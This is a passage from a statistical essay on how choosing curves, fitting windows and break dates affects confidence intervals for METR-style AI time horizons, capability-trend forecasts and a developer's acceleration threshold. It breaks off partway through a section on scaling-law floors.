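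Bayesian regions for the size of the error over a whole curve are less dependable. Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, found that their coverage tends to be higher than stated. But for almost every curve drawn from the assumed Bayesian model, coverage falls below any positive level, however low, at infinitely many sample sizes.

Average coverage is even less informative about forecasts, because it includes only observed dates. In the line-or-quadratic example with a true curvature of one standard error, coverage averages about 89% over the observed dates, but it is about 81% at the last score, 45% a quarter of a data window later and 20% half a window later. An evaluator who checked the intervals against the true curve at the observed dates would see only a modest shortfall.

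Beyond the last score, the usual smoothing spline continues as a straight line. Its interval widens with distance at a rate determined by the smoothing parameter λ, which is estimated from past scores. The interval is therefore wide enough only if the trend bends about as much in the future as it appeared to in the past. Gu and Wahba warn that estimates become meaningless far enough from the data, and suggest showing the fitted curve only where its estimated uncertainty is below a chosen limit.

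## Choosing the curve behind a single AI system's time horizon

The previous sections took the scores as given, apart from noise. But METR reads each time horizon off a fitted curve, so the horizons already depend on a choice about smoothness before anyone fits a trend to them. Most AI systems' horizons lie well inside the range of task lengths, where this choice should matter less than in a forecast, but the strongest systems' horizons lie close to the longest tasks.

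### From task results to a time horizon

METR estimates time horizons with a suite called Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Where it can, METR times skilled people on a task and sets its length to the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. For the rest it relies mainly on expert estimates, and it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Each AI system typically attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

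METR then fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate.

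The same two numbers also fix the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Thomas Kwa notes in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that getting better at very long tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. The curve then gives a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task and a 37% chance on a 30-hour one. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so there is no data on how the curve falls from there to zero.

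METR computes the interval with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each resample. The 95% interval for an early GPT-4 was 1.6 to 6.9 minutes around an estimate of 3.5, about a factor of two in each direction. The interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and 5.5 above it.

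Every resample is fitted with a logistic curve, so the interval reflects uncertainty about which tasks were drawn but not about the curve's shape. If success doesn't follow a logistic curve, the interval is for the 50% point of the logistic curve that would fit best with unlimited tasks of this kind, which may differ from the system's true 50% point.

### Other curves for the same results

Alexander Barry tested how much the curve's shape affects time horizon estimates in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The logistic curve handles very easy tasks poorly. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a failure where the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure where it gave 50%. These failures make the best-fitting curve flatter, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks when there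 are few long tasks in the data to constrain the other end.

Barry changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered record is strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Barry then fitted eleven alternatives. Some kept a logistic curve but gave all systems the same slope or capped success at 99.5%. Others used curves with thicker tails, minimized squared error instead of maximizing likelihood, or used splines and local averages. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by about 1.5-fold for the 50% horizon and 2-fold for the 80% horizon, and estimates for most other systems varied less. Most of the changes lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems, by up to 35%, which would put Opus 4.6 at about 7.8 hours. Barry concluded that estimates from reasonable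 methods generally stay inside the intervals, and that the selection of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis.

A bias can be small enough to stay inside the confidence interval and still reduce its coverage. Suppose the logistic curve overstates the horizon, so that the true value is 35% below what the curve would give with unlimited tasks. On a log scale, that is about half the distance from the estimate to the lower limit, or roughly one standard error. If the errors are roughly normal, coverage falls from 95% to about 82%, and restoring 95% coverage requires multiplying the standard error by about 2.7 instead of 1.96.

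The effects of these choices can also add up. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human timings are within about 3-fold of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within 4-fold. This noise tends to inflate the top of the range, because the lengths of the tasks that look longest are often overestimated. Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon responded, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6, in hours.

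| Curve | 50% horizon | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, same slope for all systems | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The last column leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and its values are close to the interval's lower limit of 5.3 hours. Part of that drop comes from the selection of tasks, which the bootstrap covers. Barry warns against relying on the exact figures because adding the same amount of noise again sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. By contrast, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The same check found that carrying the uncertainty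 in human times through the analysis widens the intervals by 14%.

One such choice, a penalty in METR's code that made the curves slightly too flat, went unnoticed for a long time. Removing it in March 2026 lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The bootstrap did not reveal the problem, because it applied the same penalty in every resample.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a more extreme case, from a different set of tasks that the system had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. The set had too few long tasks to determine the curve. When the analysts added ten hypothetical benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the system would fail them all, the estimated horizon fell from 150 minutes to about 19, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour, far below the original estimate.

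Defensible analyses can differ much more in their estimates of 80% horizons. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), modelled how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and concluded that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too high. Barry's more flexible curves, which directly follow the average success rate at each length, mostly raised the 80% horizon. The tenfold drop therefore probably depends on how Moss models difficulty.

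### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Barry's splines fitted each system separately, which leaves few tasks for each curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, pooled 26 AI systems instead. In their simpler model, a single function f converts the logarithm of human time into difficulty for AI, and each system has its own ability a:

log-odds of success = a − β × f(log t).

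METR's logistic curve is the special case in which f is a straight line, except that METR also gives each system its own β. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a smooth curve that never falls. Their second model adds random differences in difficulty between families and between tasks, and accounts for repeated attempts tending to agree. All attempts by a system at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with roughly 60% if attempts were independent.

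They compared these models with a logistic curve that has one slope for all systems, the version that had predicted best in Barry's tests. They split the 79 families into five groups, fitted each model on four groups and scored its predictions on the fifth. They used four scores, each with three ways of weighting tasks and families, for a total of 12 measures. Two of the scores measure the accuracy of the horizon directly. The one for the 50% horizon counts failures on tasks shorter than the estimated horizon and successes on longer ones. Both new models had better point scores than the one-slope curve on all 12 measures.

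The gain came mostly from the range between about 2 and 30 minutes, where f is nearly flat and a straight line can't follow it. A 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new models changed the 50% horizon substantially, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

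Both analyses use METR's tasks, so the gap must come mostly from the shape of the curve rather than from luck in which tasks METR included. But the new estimates are uncertain too, and Nguyen and Fithian report no intervals for them. Where f is flat, a small error in a system's estimated ability becomes a large error in its horizon. If f rises at a quarter of its usual rate, the same error in ability moves the logarithm of the horizon four times as far. Intervals based on a straight line don't account for this, so they are probably too narrow in the flat stretch as well as off-centre.

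Barry's finding is compatible with this one because the two come mostly from different parts of the range. At the top of the range, changing the curve moved the horizon by a factor of about 1.5, while the upper end of the Opus 4.6 interval is 12 times the lower end. In the GPT-4 era, the upper end was only about four times the lower end, and the flat stretch produced shifts that went outside the interval. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. But all three use one slope for every system, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of switching from separate slopes to a shared one. In Barry's note, that switch alone lowered the Opus 4.6 horizon by about 30%.

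### What a better held-out score justifies

Barry had scored the curves similarly, leaving out one task family at a time for each system and predicting the system's results on it. The shared slope did best on both measures, though several other curves came close. Barry's explanation was that estimating a separate slope for each system adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

That is a good reason to use the shared slope for prediction, but it doesn't mean that the slopes are equal. Suppose giving a system its own slope doubles the standard error of its estimated horizon. The shared-slope estimate then has the smaller average squared error as long as its bias is less than √3 (about 1.73) times its standard error. But when the bias is just under that limit, the estimate's ordinary 95% interval contains the true horizon only about 59% of the time.

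The list of curves wasn't fixed in advance either. Barry first tried pulling the slopes towards their average, saw that predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, and added the shared slope as the limiting case. This is a sensible way to find a good curve, but it rules out the simultaneous intervals described earlier.

Nguyen and Fithian attach intervals to the differences in score, which measure how much better the new models predict, treating the task family as the unit. For most individual systems, these intervals include zero, and the evidence for the new models comes mainly from pooling all 26 systems. An evaluator who wants a horizon for one system therefore has fairly weak evidence about which curve suits it, even though the pooled ranking is consistent.

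### Repeating the choice in every resample

The direct repair is to put the choice of curve inside the bootstrap. Efron proposed a method of this kind in 2014, and *Bootstrap Approximation of Model Selection Probabilities for Multimodel Inference Frameworks* sets out a version for regression. For time horizons, it could work as follows:

1. Draw families, tasks and attempts at random with replacement, using the same families and tasks for all AI systems so that shared curves can be fitted.
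2. Fit every candidate curve to the resample and score each one by cross-validation. Copies of the same family must stay in the same group, or the held-out data will also be in the training data.
3. Keep the curve with the best score and record its horizon.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and average the recorded horizons.

Efron used 4,000 resamples in an example, according to *Focused Information Criteria* (2026). The average of the estimates across resamples is called a bootstrap smoothed estimate, because it replaces an abrupt switch between curves with a gradual one. To find its standard deviation with Efron's formula, the analyst first calculates, for each data point, the covariance across resamples between the number of times the point was drawn and the resulting estimate. The standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared covariances, and the interval is the smoothed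 estimate ± 1.96 standard deviations.

The computation required is considerable but not prohibitive. Kwa estimates that METR's existing pipeline runs roughly 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the bootstrap. Choosing among twelve curves with five-fold cross-validation would take about 60 fits for each one METR runs now, or about 18 million in total, and splines are slower to fit than logistic curves.

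In the previous section's line-or-quadratic forecast, the ordinary interval after selection had about 20% coverage when the true curvature was one standard error. Efron's interval, with unlimited resamples, raises this to about 78%. Its coverage is lowest at a slightly larger curvature, where it is about 75%, still well short of 95%.

The smoothed interval is also wide. Its average half-width is 4.5 standard errors of the line's forecast when the trend is straight and 5.6 when the curvature is one standard error, whereas an evaluator who always used the quadratic could get 75% coverage with a half-width of 4.1.

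More general calculations give similar results. Kabaila and Wijethunga (2016), in *Confidence intervals centered on bootstrap smoothed estimators*, studied a test that chooses between two nested regression models, and found that Efron's interval has better coverage than the ordinary interval computed after the same test. But their *On confidence intervals centered on bootstrap smoothed estimators* (2019) reports that when the noise level is known, Efron's interval is not substantially better than the larger model's interval with the same minimum coverage. When the noise level has to be estimated, they found that Efron's interval does have an advantage in some circumstances. These results are consistent with Leeb and Pötscher's proof that no resampling scheme can reliably estimate how an estimate varies after model selection.

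The resampling method also affects which curve is selected. *Bootstrap-after-Bootstrap Model Averaging for Reducing Model Uncertainty in Model Selection* warns that when resamples are built from one fitted model's residuals, selection tends to favour that model again. It adds a second layer of resampling to correct for this. METR resamples tasks and attempts directly, so it would avoid this problem.

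For time horizons, the equivalent of always using the quadratic would be fitting a flexible curve to each system without selection. Kwa would prefer some kind of spline in principle but thinks the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. Repeating the selection in each resample may therefore be the best available option for systems in the middle of the range, provided the candidate curves include shared splines like those of Nguyen and Fithian. If the candidates were all logistic curves, they would miss the flat stretch in every resample.

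Near the top of the range, the evaluator needs longer tasks more than a better bootstrap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's November 2026 update added tasks far longer than those in the original suite. These should help locate the 50% point for the strongest systems, but Nguyen and Fithian caution that difficulty need not keep rising linearly with the logarithm of human time. The longer tasks could include another flat stretch or a steep one, and resampling the original suite can't reveal either.

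## Choosing the shape of the capability trend over time

After METR estimates a time horizon for each AI system, a forecaster has to choose a curve to fit to them. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so METR's method doesn't force the exponential growth in its plot. But other curves fit the same horizons about as well and lead to very different forecasts.

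### Four shapes with nearly equal scores

Moss fitted four trends in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. All four used the same Bayesian model of how AI systems perform on METR's tasks and differed only in how ability changes with release date. In the linear trend, ability rises at a constant rate, so the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic trend allows that growth to speed up, the power law allows it to speed up or slow down, and the saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling. The newest system in the data was GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

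Moss compared the four trends by leave-one-out cross-validation, and their scores were within about 6 points of each other. Moss then calculated when each trend would reach a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years.

| Trend | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
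| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

The saturating trend almost never reaches either threshold.

For the 125-year horizon, the linear trend's interval begins 18 months after the quadratic trend's mean date, and the quadratic interval ends four months before the linear mean date. Each interval therefore excludes the other trend's mean date, although the two trends fit the data almost equally well. The disagreement is smaller for the one-month horizon, where the linear mean date falls just inside the quadratic interval.

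Modest curvature is enough to produce this gap. The two thresholds are about 10.6 doublings apart. Going by the mean dates, the linear trend averages 4.4 months per doubling between them, and the quadratic averages 2.4. The quadratic's growth rate therefore rises by roughly 0.5 doublings per year each year, less than the 0.9 implied by METR's two doubling times.

The near-tie in scores is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Moss lets each AI system's ability depart from the trend. If the cross-validation leaves out one task result at a time, as is usual, the model can estimate a system's ability from its other results, and the trend hardly affects the prediction. Leaving out all the newest systems would test the trend better, but few systems would remain for fitting it.

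A METR researcher replied that METR had data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the shapes would probably fit the earlier years badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then refitted all four trends to the combined data, but their scores were even closer, within about 3 points, so the older data didn't settle the choice among them. The longer series also had a visible kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth trend followed well. This suggested a fifth shape, two straight lines with a break between them.

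### Taking the union

A cautious forecaster could report every date that falls inside at least one of the intervals. For the 125-year horizon, the union over the three growing trends runs from July 2028 to October 2033, which is 63 months, compared with 28 for the linear interval alone. Adding the saturating trend removes the upper end, because the forecast then has to include the possibility that the horizon is never reached.

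Like Rambachan and Roth's union, this one has at least 95% coverage if at least one of its intervals does. That condition could fail if the true trend has a kink, or if it follows one of the three shapes but the interval for that shape is too narrow. Moss says all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human task times as exactly known.

These are also Bayesian intervals, so each contains 95% of the probability that the model assigns to the crossing date, given the data, the trend's shape and the prior assumptions about its parameters. Intervals computed this way from repeated samples wouldn't necessarily contain the true date 95% of the time. With few systems to determine the curvature, the priors can matter a good deal, and Moss didn't test how much the results depend on them.

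If a forecaster is sure that one of the three growing trends is right, the union has at least a 95% Bayesian probability of containing the crossing date, whatever weights the forecaster gives those trends. If the forecaster instead gives the saturating trend a 20% chance, that probability drops to between 76% and 80%.

The union is also lopsided, because it includes a speed-up of about 0.5 doublings per year squared but no slowdown of the same size. If growth had started to slow at that rate in December 2025, it would stop within six years, after about eight more doublings. The trend would never reach the 125-year horizon, which is about 18 doublings away. A forecaster who set M at 0.5 would have to allow for both the speed-up and the slowdown.

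### S-curves and hyperbolas

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) used a different criterion, mean squared error. It fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 state-of-the-art systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The S-curve's error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, and its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025.

But METR fits its curve by minimizing squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fit their S-curve by minimizing squared error in the horizon itself. They also use the second measure to compare the two curves, so the longest horizons almost entirely determine the result. Predicting four minutes for a one-minute horizon gives a squared error of 9, in minutes squared, while missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% gives 256. On a logarithmic scale, the first miss has about 200 times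 the squared error of the second. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

They also fitted a model with two S-curves, one for base capabilities and one for reasoning, whose effects multiply. Its forecast matched METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off. They support this model with a theorem that products of evenly spaced S-curves grow exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and finally level off. Growth can never speed up in the theorem because each S-curve's growth rate only falls, so the theorem doesn't explain why METR's horizons grew faster after 2023 than before. The fitted model can allow for this faster growth because its reasoning component switches on only for reasoning models.

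A hyperbolic trend proposed after METR measured GPT-5 was compared incorrectly with an exponential because the two curves were fitted on different scales. The proposal used the curve C/(T − t)^q, which becomes infinite at date T, and reported that even the simplest version, with q = 1, had a third of the exponential's squared error. However, the hyperbola was fitted to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms. When a reader refitted the exponential to the horizons, its error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2, and the proposal's author accepted the correction. The curves with q = 1, 2 and 3 predicted that the horizon would become infinite in November 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, and it did not.

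Other analyses found little support for hyperbolas. For systems released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizon much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Moss fitted a trend that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely changed the estimate of that date from the one implied by the prior assumptions.

The table compares the criteria, including the one from Epoch AI's comparison of eight shapes, described in the first section.

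| Analysis | Criterion | What a good score shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, March 2025 | Fit to the horizons already measured | The curve describes the past |
| Moss | Prediction of left-out results | The model predicts results from the same period |
| Ge and colleagues | Squared error in the horizon, on the data used for fitting | The curve is close to the longest horizons |
| Hyperbolic proposal | The same, but with the exponential fitted to logarithms | Very little, until corrected |
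| Epoch AI | Prediction of later scores | The curve forecasts well over short periods |

Only Epoch AI's criterion tests forecasts, and it provides little evidence about forecasts several years ahead. None of the criteria justifies reporting the selected curve's interval as if the analyst had chosen the curve before seeing the data.

### The fitting window

A forecaster who has chosen a straight line still has to choose its starting date. In METR's data, the doubling time is 196 days from 2019 (95% interval 162 to 223), 131 days from 2023 (107 to 161) and 89 days from 2024. The two intervals don't overlap. At these rates, a year of growth would multiply the horizon by 3.6, 6.9 or 17.

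Choosing a window is a form of model selection, because leaving out the earlier scores is the same as letting the trend follow any path before the window starts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the post-2023 rate on the grounds that it better reflects the period in which people have used frontier AI for research. Choosing a window for a reason based on the subject matter is better than choosing the line that fits best. But the resulting range for annual growth, 1.57 to 2.36 in natural-log units, allows only for noise within the chosen window, not for the choice of window, and it excludes the rates from the other two windows, about 1.3 and 2.8.

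In the earlier twelve-score example, suppose M is 1 and the evaluator wants the growth rate at the date of the last score. A fitted line estimates the growth rate at the middle of its window, so a longer window reduces noise but gives a more outdated estimate.

| Scores used | Standard error | Worst-case bias | Usual half-width | Worst-case coverage | Honest half-width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
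| Last 4 | 1.07 | 0.38 | 2.1 | 94% | 2.2 |
| Last 6 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 81% | 1.6 |
| All 12 | 0.20 | 1.38 | 0.4 | about 0% | 1.7 |

All figures except coverage are in doublings per year. The half-width of the usual interval varies by a factor of five across the windows, while that of the honest interval varies by a factor of less than 1.5. An evaluator who chose the window with the narrowest usual interval would use all twelve scores, and that window has the worst coverage.

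The window also affects the doubling time more than most of the measurement problems in the previous section. Moving the start of the window from 2019 to 2023 shortens METR's doubling time by a third, while ErnestScribbler found that different ways of handling uncertain human task times changed it by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. The one untested problem that could matter is that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks.

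Changing the tasks can also look like a change in the trend. When METR moved to its larger task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR said this was probably because the new tasks had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A forecaster who combines results from two suites could mistake such a difference for an acceleration.

### When the data choose the break

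An analyst can choose a starting date for the trend, or fit two lines and estimate from the data where one ends and the other begins. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did both in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 results from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each system. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with a different scale.

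A single line fitted to the frontier systems rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line forecasts about 4.4 units for October 2028, which corresponds to an estimated time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

Ho and colleagues also checked how this kind of forecast would have done earlier. A line fitted at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived. They deliberately chose the least favourable date, just before the first of those models, so this wasn't a typical test. But it shows that a straight-line forecast can be wrong when the trend changes slope right after the last score.

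The two-line fit put the break in spring 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The later rate is just above the top of the single line's interval. If that rate continued for three years, the score would be 0.42 units higher than at 0.55 a year, and by the paper's conversion the time horizon would be nearly five times as long. So the published interval for the growth rate excludes the result of another reasonable fit to the same scores.

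The break itself is uncertain. Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and found that it usually detected a true doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. But when there was no acceleration, it still reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. In the real data, the acceleration was 1.95-fold, just below their threshold of 2.

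### Intervals after an estimated break

Analysts usually estimate the break date and then compute ordinary intervals as if they had known the date in advance. *sysbreak* (2026), which describes software for finding breaks, gives the standard justification. As the sample grows, the estimated break date becomes accurate so quickly that its error no longer affects the distribution of the estimated growth rates on either side. But at any sample size, some breaks are too small for this argument to hold.

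In *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference*, Elliott and Müller (2008) studied an average that shifts once, at an unknown date, and measured how estimating that date affects confidence intervals for the average after the shift. An estimated date that is too early biases the estimate by including data from before the shift, while one that is too late only wastes some data. Nominal 95% intervals for the later average contained the true value as little as 71% of the time. The worst case was a moderate shift near the end of the period, which is also where forecasters most want to find a change in AI progress.

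Testing for a break first, and ignoring it if the test finds nothing, reduced coverage further. An analyst using the usual estimate would need about 4.9 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to guarantee 95% coverage. Elliott and Müller developed a better method, which uses 2.01 standard errors when the break is obvious and a more cautious test when it isn't. For American productivity growth, it gave an interval of 1.99% to 3.37%, only slightly wider than the ordinary interval of 1.97% to 3.27%. An analyst can't know how much the correction will widen the interval before calculating it.

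*Inference After Estimation of Breaks* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2020) examines the size of the change at the estimated break. If the trend has no break, an analyst who tries every date and keeps the one where two lines improve the fit most tends to pick the date where noise makes the change look largest. The estimated change is then too far from zero, in either direction.

They simulated this using data on how the white population of city neighbourhoods changed as the minority share rose. With no true break, ordinary 95% intervals had 75.0% coverage in the Chicago simulations and 61.5% in the Los Angeles ones, even though each city had around 2,000 observations. With one large break, coverage was about 95% in both.

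Andrews and colleagues offer three corrections:

- **Projection:** The analyst widens the interval enough to cover the change at every candidate date at once. This is the same idea as Berk and colleagues' K, with break dates in place of submodels.
- **Conditional:** The analyst adjusts for the break date that was chosen, as in the conditional methods described earlier. A large rise or a large fall could each have led to that date, so the possible estimates form separate ranges.
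- **Hybrid:** The analyst combines the two, using a very wide projection interval to rule out extreme values and the conditional method to narrow down the rest.

The conditional, projection and hybrid intervals all restored coverage to about 95% or more. When there was no break, the conditional intervals were up to a third longer than the projection intervals. The hybrid intervals were 6% to 31% shorter than the projection intervals in every case, so Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid for analysts who want 95% coverage across all samples.

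Andrews and colleagues add artificial noise to the estimates to create two independent versions, one for choosing the break and one for measuring the change. Splitting the data in two doesn't work here, because the question is whether the later data differ from the earlier data.

Their intervals stay valid even if progress changed gradually and the two-line model is wrong. But they then cover a projection target, which is the change that the best-fitting pair of lines would show at the chosen date. They don't cover a future bend, so anyone using the later line to forecast still needs to set M.

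### How the forecasts turned out

Nguyen and Fithian report that METR added systems to its original plot one by one until Claude Mythos in May 2026. By then the tasks had become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks. The warning about measurements above 16 hours came with the Mythos result.

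A month before METR published its measurement, Donahue (2026) predicted a time horizon of 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, one of the few forecasts made on the record. Donahue based the prediction on a line relating general capability scores to time horizons, fitted to 14 reasoning-era systems out of the 19 available. METR considered its measurements unreliable at 16 hours, so the result couldn't test the forecast closely.

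METR resumed the series in November 2026 with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that systems such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. We can compare this with one-year forecasts that someone could have made from the January 2026 estimates, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours.

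| Trend | Growth in a year | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's line from 2019 | 3.6-fold | 18 hours |
| METR's line from 2023 | 6.9-fold | 35 hours |
| Quadratic, using the curvature estimated above | about 13-fold | about 65 hours |
| METR's line from 2024 | 17-fold | 86 hours |

The line starting in 2023 came closest to a 40-hour work week. The line starting in 2019 was too low by a little over one doubling, and the quadratic and the line starting in 2024 were too high by about one. These differences are small compared with the noise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spanned 3.6 doublings, and the new tasks add more uncertainty. So we can't tell from this result whether the trend is straight or accelerating, or which starting date was right.

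Later measurements count heavily against the single S-curve. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at its steepest point, which the fitted curve reached in June 2025. METR put GPT-5, released two months later, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly be above five hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached that level in December 2025, before the analysis came out. Eleven days after it came out, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval started at 5.3 hours. The model with two S-curves fitted the data for longer, but it predicted levelling off from July, and there was no sign of that in November.

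*METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated early in the year that horizons were growing tenfold annually, up from about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by November, though the forecast also covers 2027.

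These results are better evidence for METR's exponential than the original fit was. METR chose the exponential in March 2025, so it couldn't have used later scores to make that choice. But METR has since reported growth rates starting from 2019, 2023 and 2024, and a forecaster who picks among them after seeing the recent scores is still selecting a model.

### An acceleration threshold in a developer's safety policy

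The choice of baseline now affects a developer's safety commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for its systems as they become more capable, includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. The threshold is reached only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI doing that research.

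METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared that November. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR considered the cause uncertain. METR's broader estimate of the speedup was roughly twofold, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic had already met it.

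The factor of two was fixed before METR's analysis, but the threshold, as Cotra summarises it, doesn't specify an index, a curve or the dates of the baseline period. Those choices can change whether the threshold is met. METR's baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025, starting almost exactly at the break that Ho and colleagues found. If Anthropic's index had also grown 1.95 times as fast after that break as before it, the 1.9-fold acceleration would become 3.7-fold when measured against the earlier period. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which supports METR's later and more demanding baseline, but someone still has to decide how long a rate must last to count as sustained.

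If an analyst chose the October 2025 break because the index seemed to speed up there, the ordinary interval for the acceleration would be too narrow, for the reasons Andrews and colleagues give. An independent check is difficult because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even taken at face value, an interval from 1.3 to 3 includes accelerations well below and well above the threshold. Future readings would be easier to interpret if Anthropic named the index and the baseline dates in the policy and listed the possible break dates before the next scores arrive. An analyst could then use Andrews and colleagues' corrections to account for the choice among those dates.

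## Scaling and rare-failure curves tested on larger runs

A scaling curve relates a model's error to the computing power, data or number of parameters used to train it. Researchers can test the curve whenever they can afford a larger run, whereas a forecaster who plots capability against release date has to wait for the next system. To run the test, researchers fit the curve to cheap small runs, write down an interval for an expensive one, train that model and check whether its error falls inside the interval. Safety researchers can run a similar test for rare failures, using a few hundred queries to forecast the worst result among many thousands.

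### Floors, breaks and dropped runs

The error in a scaling curve is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The most common curve is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the computing power used in training, E is the floor that would remain with unlimited computing power, and α controls how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. Without the floor, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

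Analysts must decide whether to include a floor, whether to let α change at one or more breaks, and which of the smallest runs to leave out. An influential 2020 curve by Kaplan and colleagues had no floor, but the curve that largely replaced it has one.

Suppose an analyst has four small runs and measures computing power, C, in multiples of the smallest run's. One curve, 1.8 + 1.7 × C^(−0.15), has a floor of 1.8. A second, 3.488 × C^(−0.0634), has no floor. A third follows the second until C = 100, where its exponent halves.

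| Computing power | Loss with a floor | Loss with no floor | Loss with no floor and a break at 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 30 | 2.82 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
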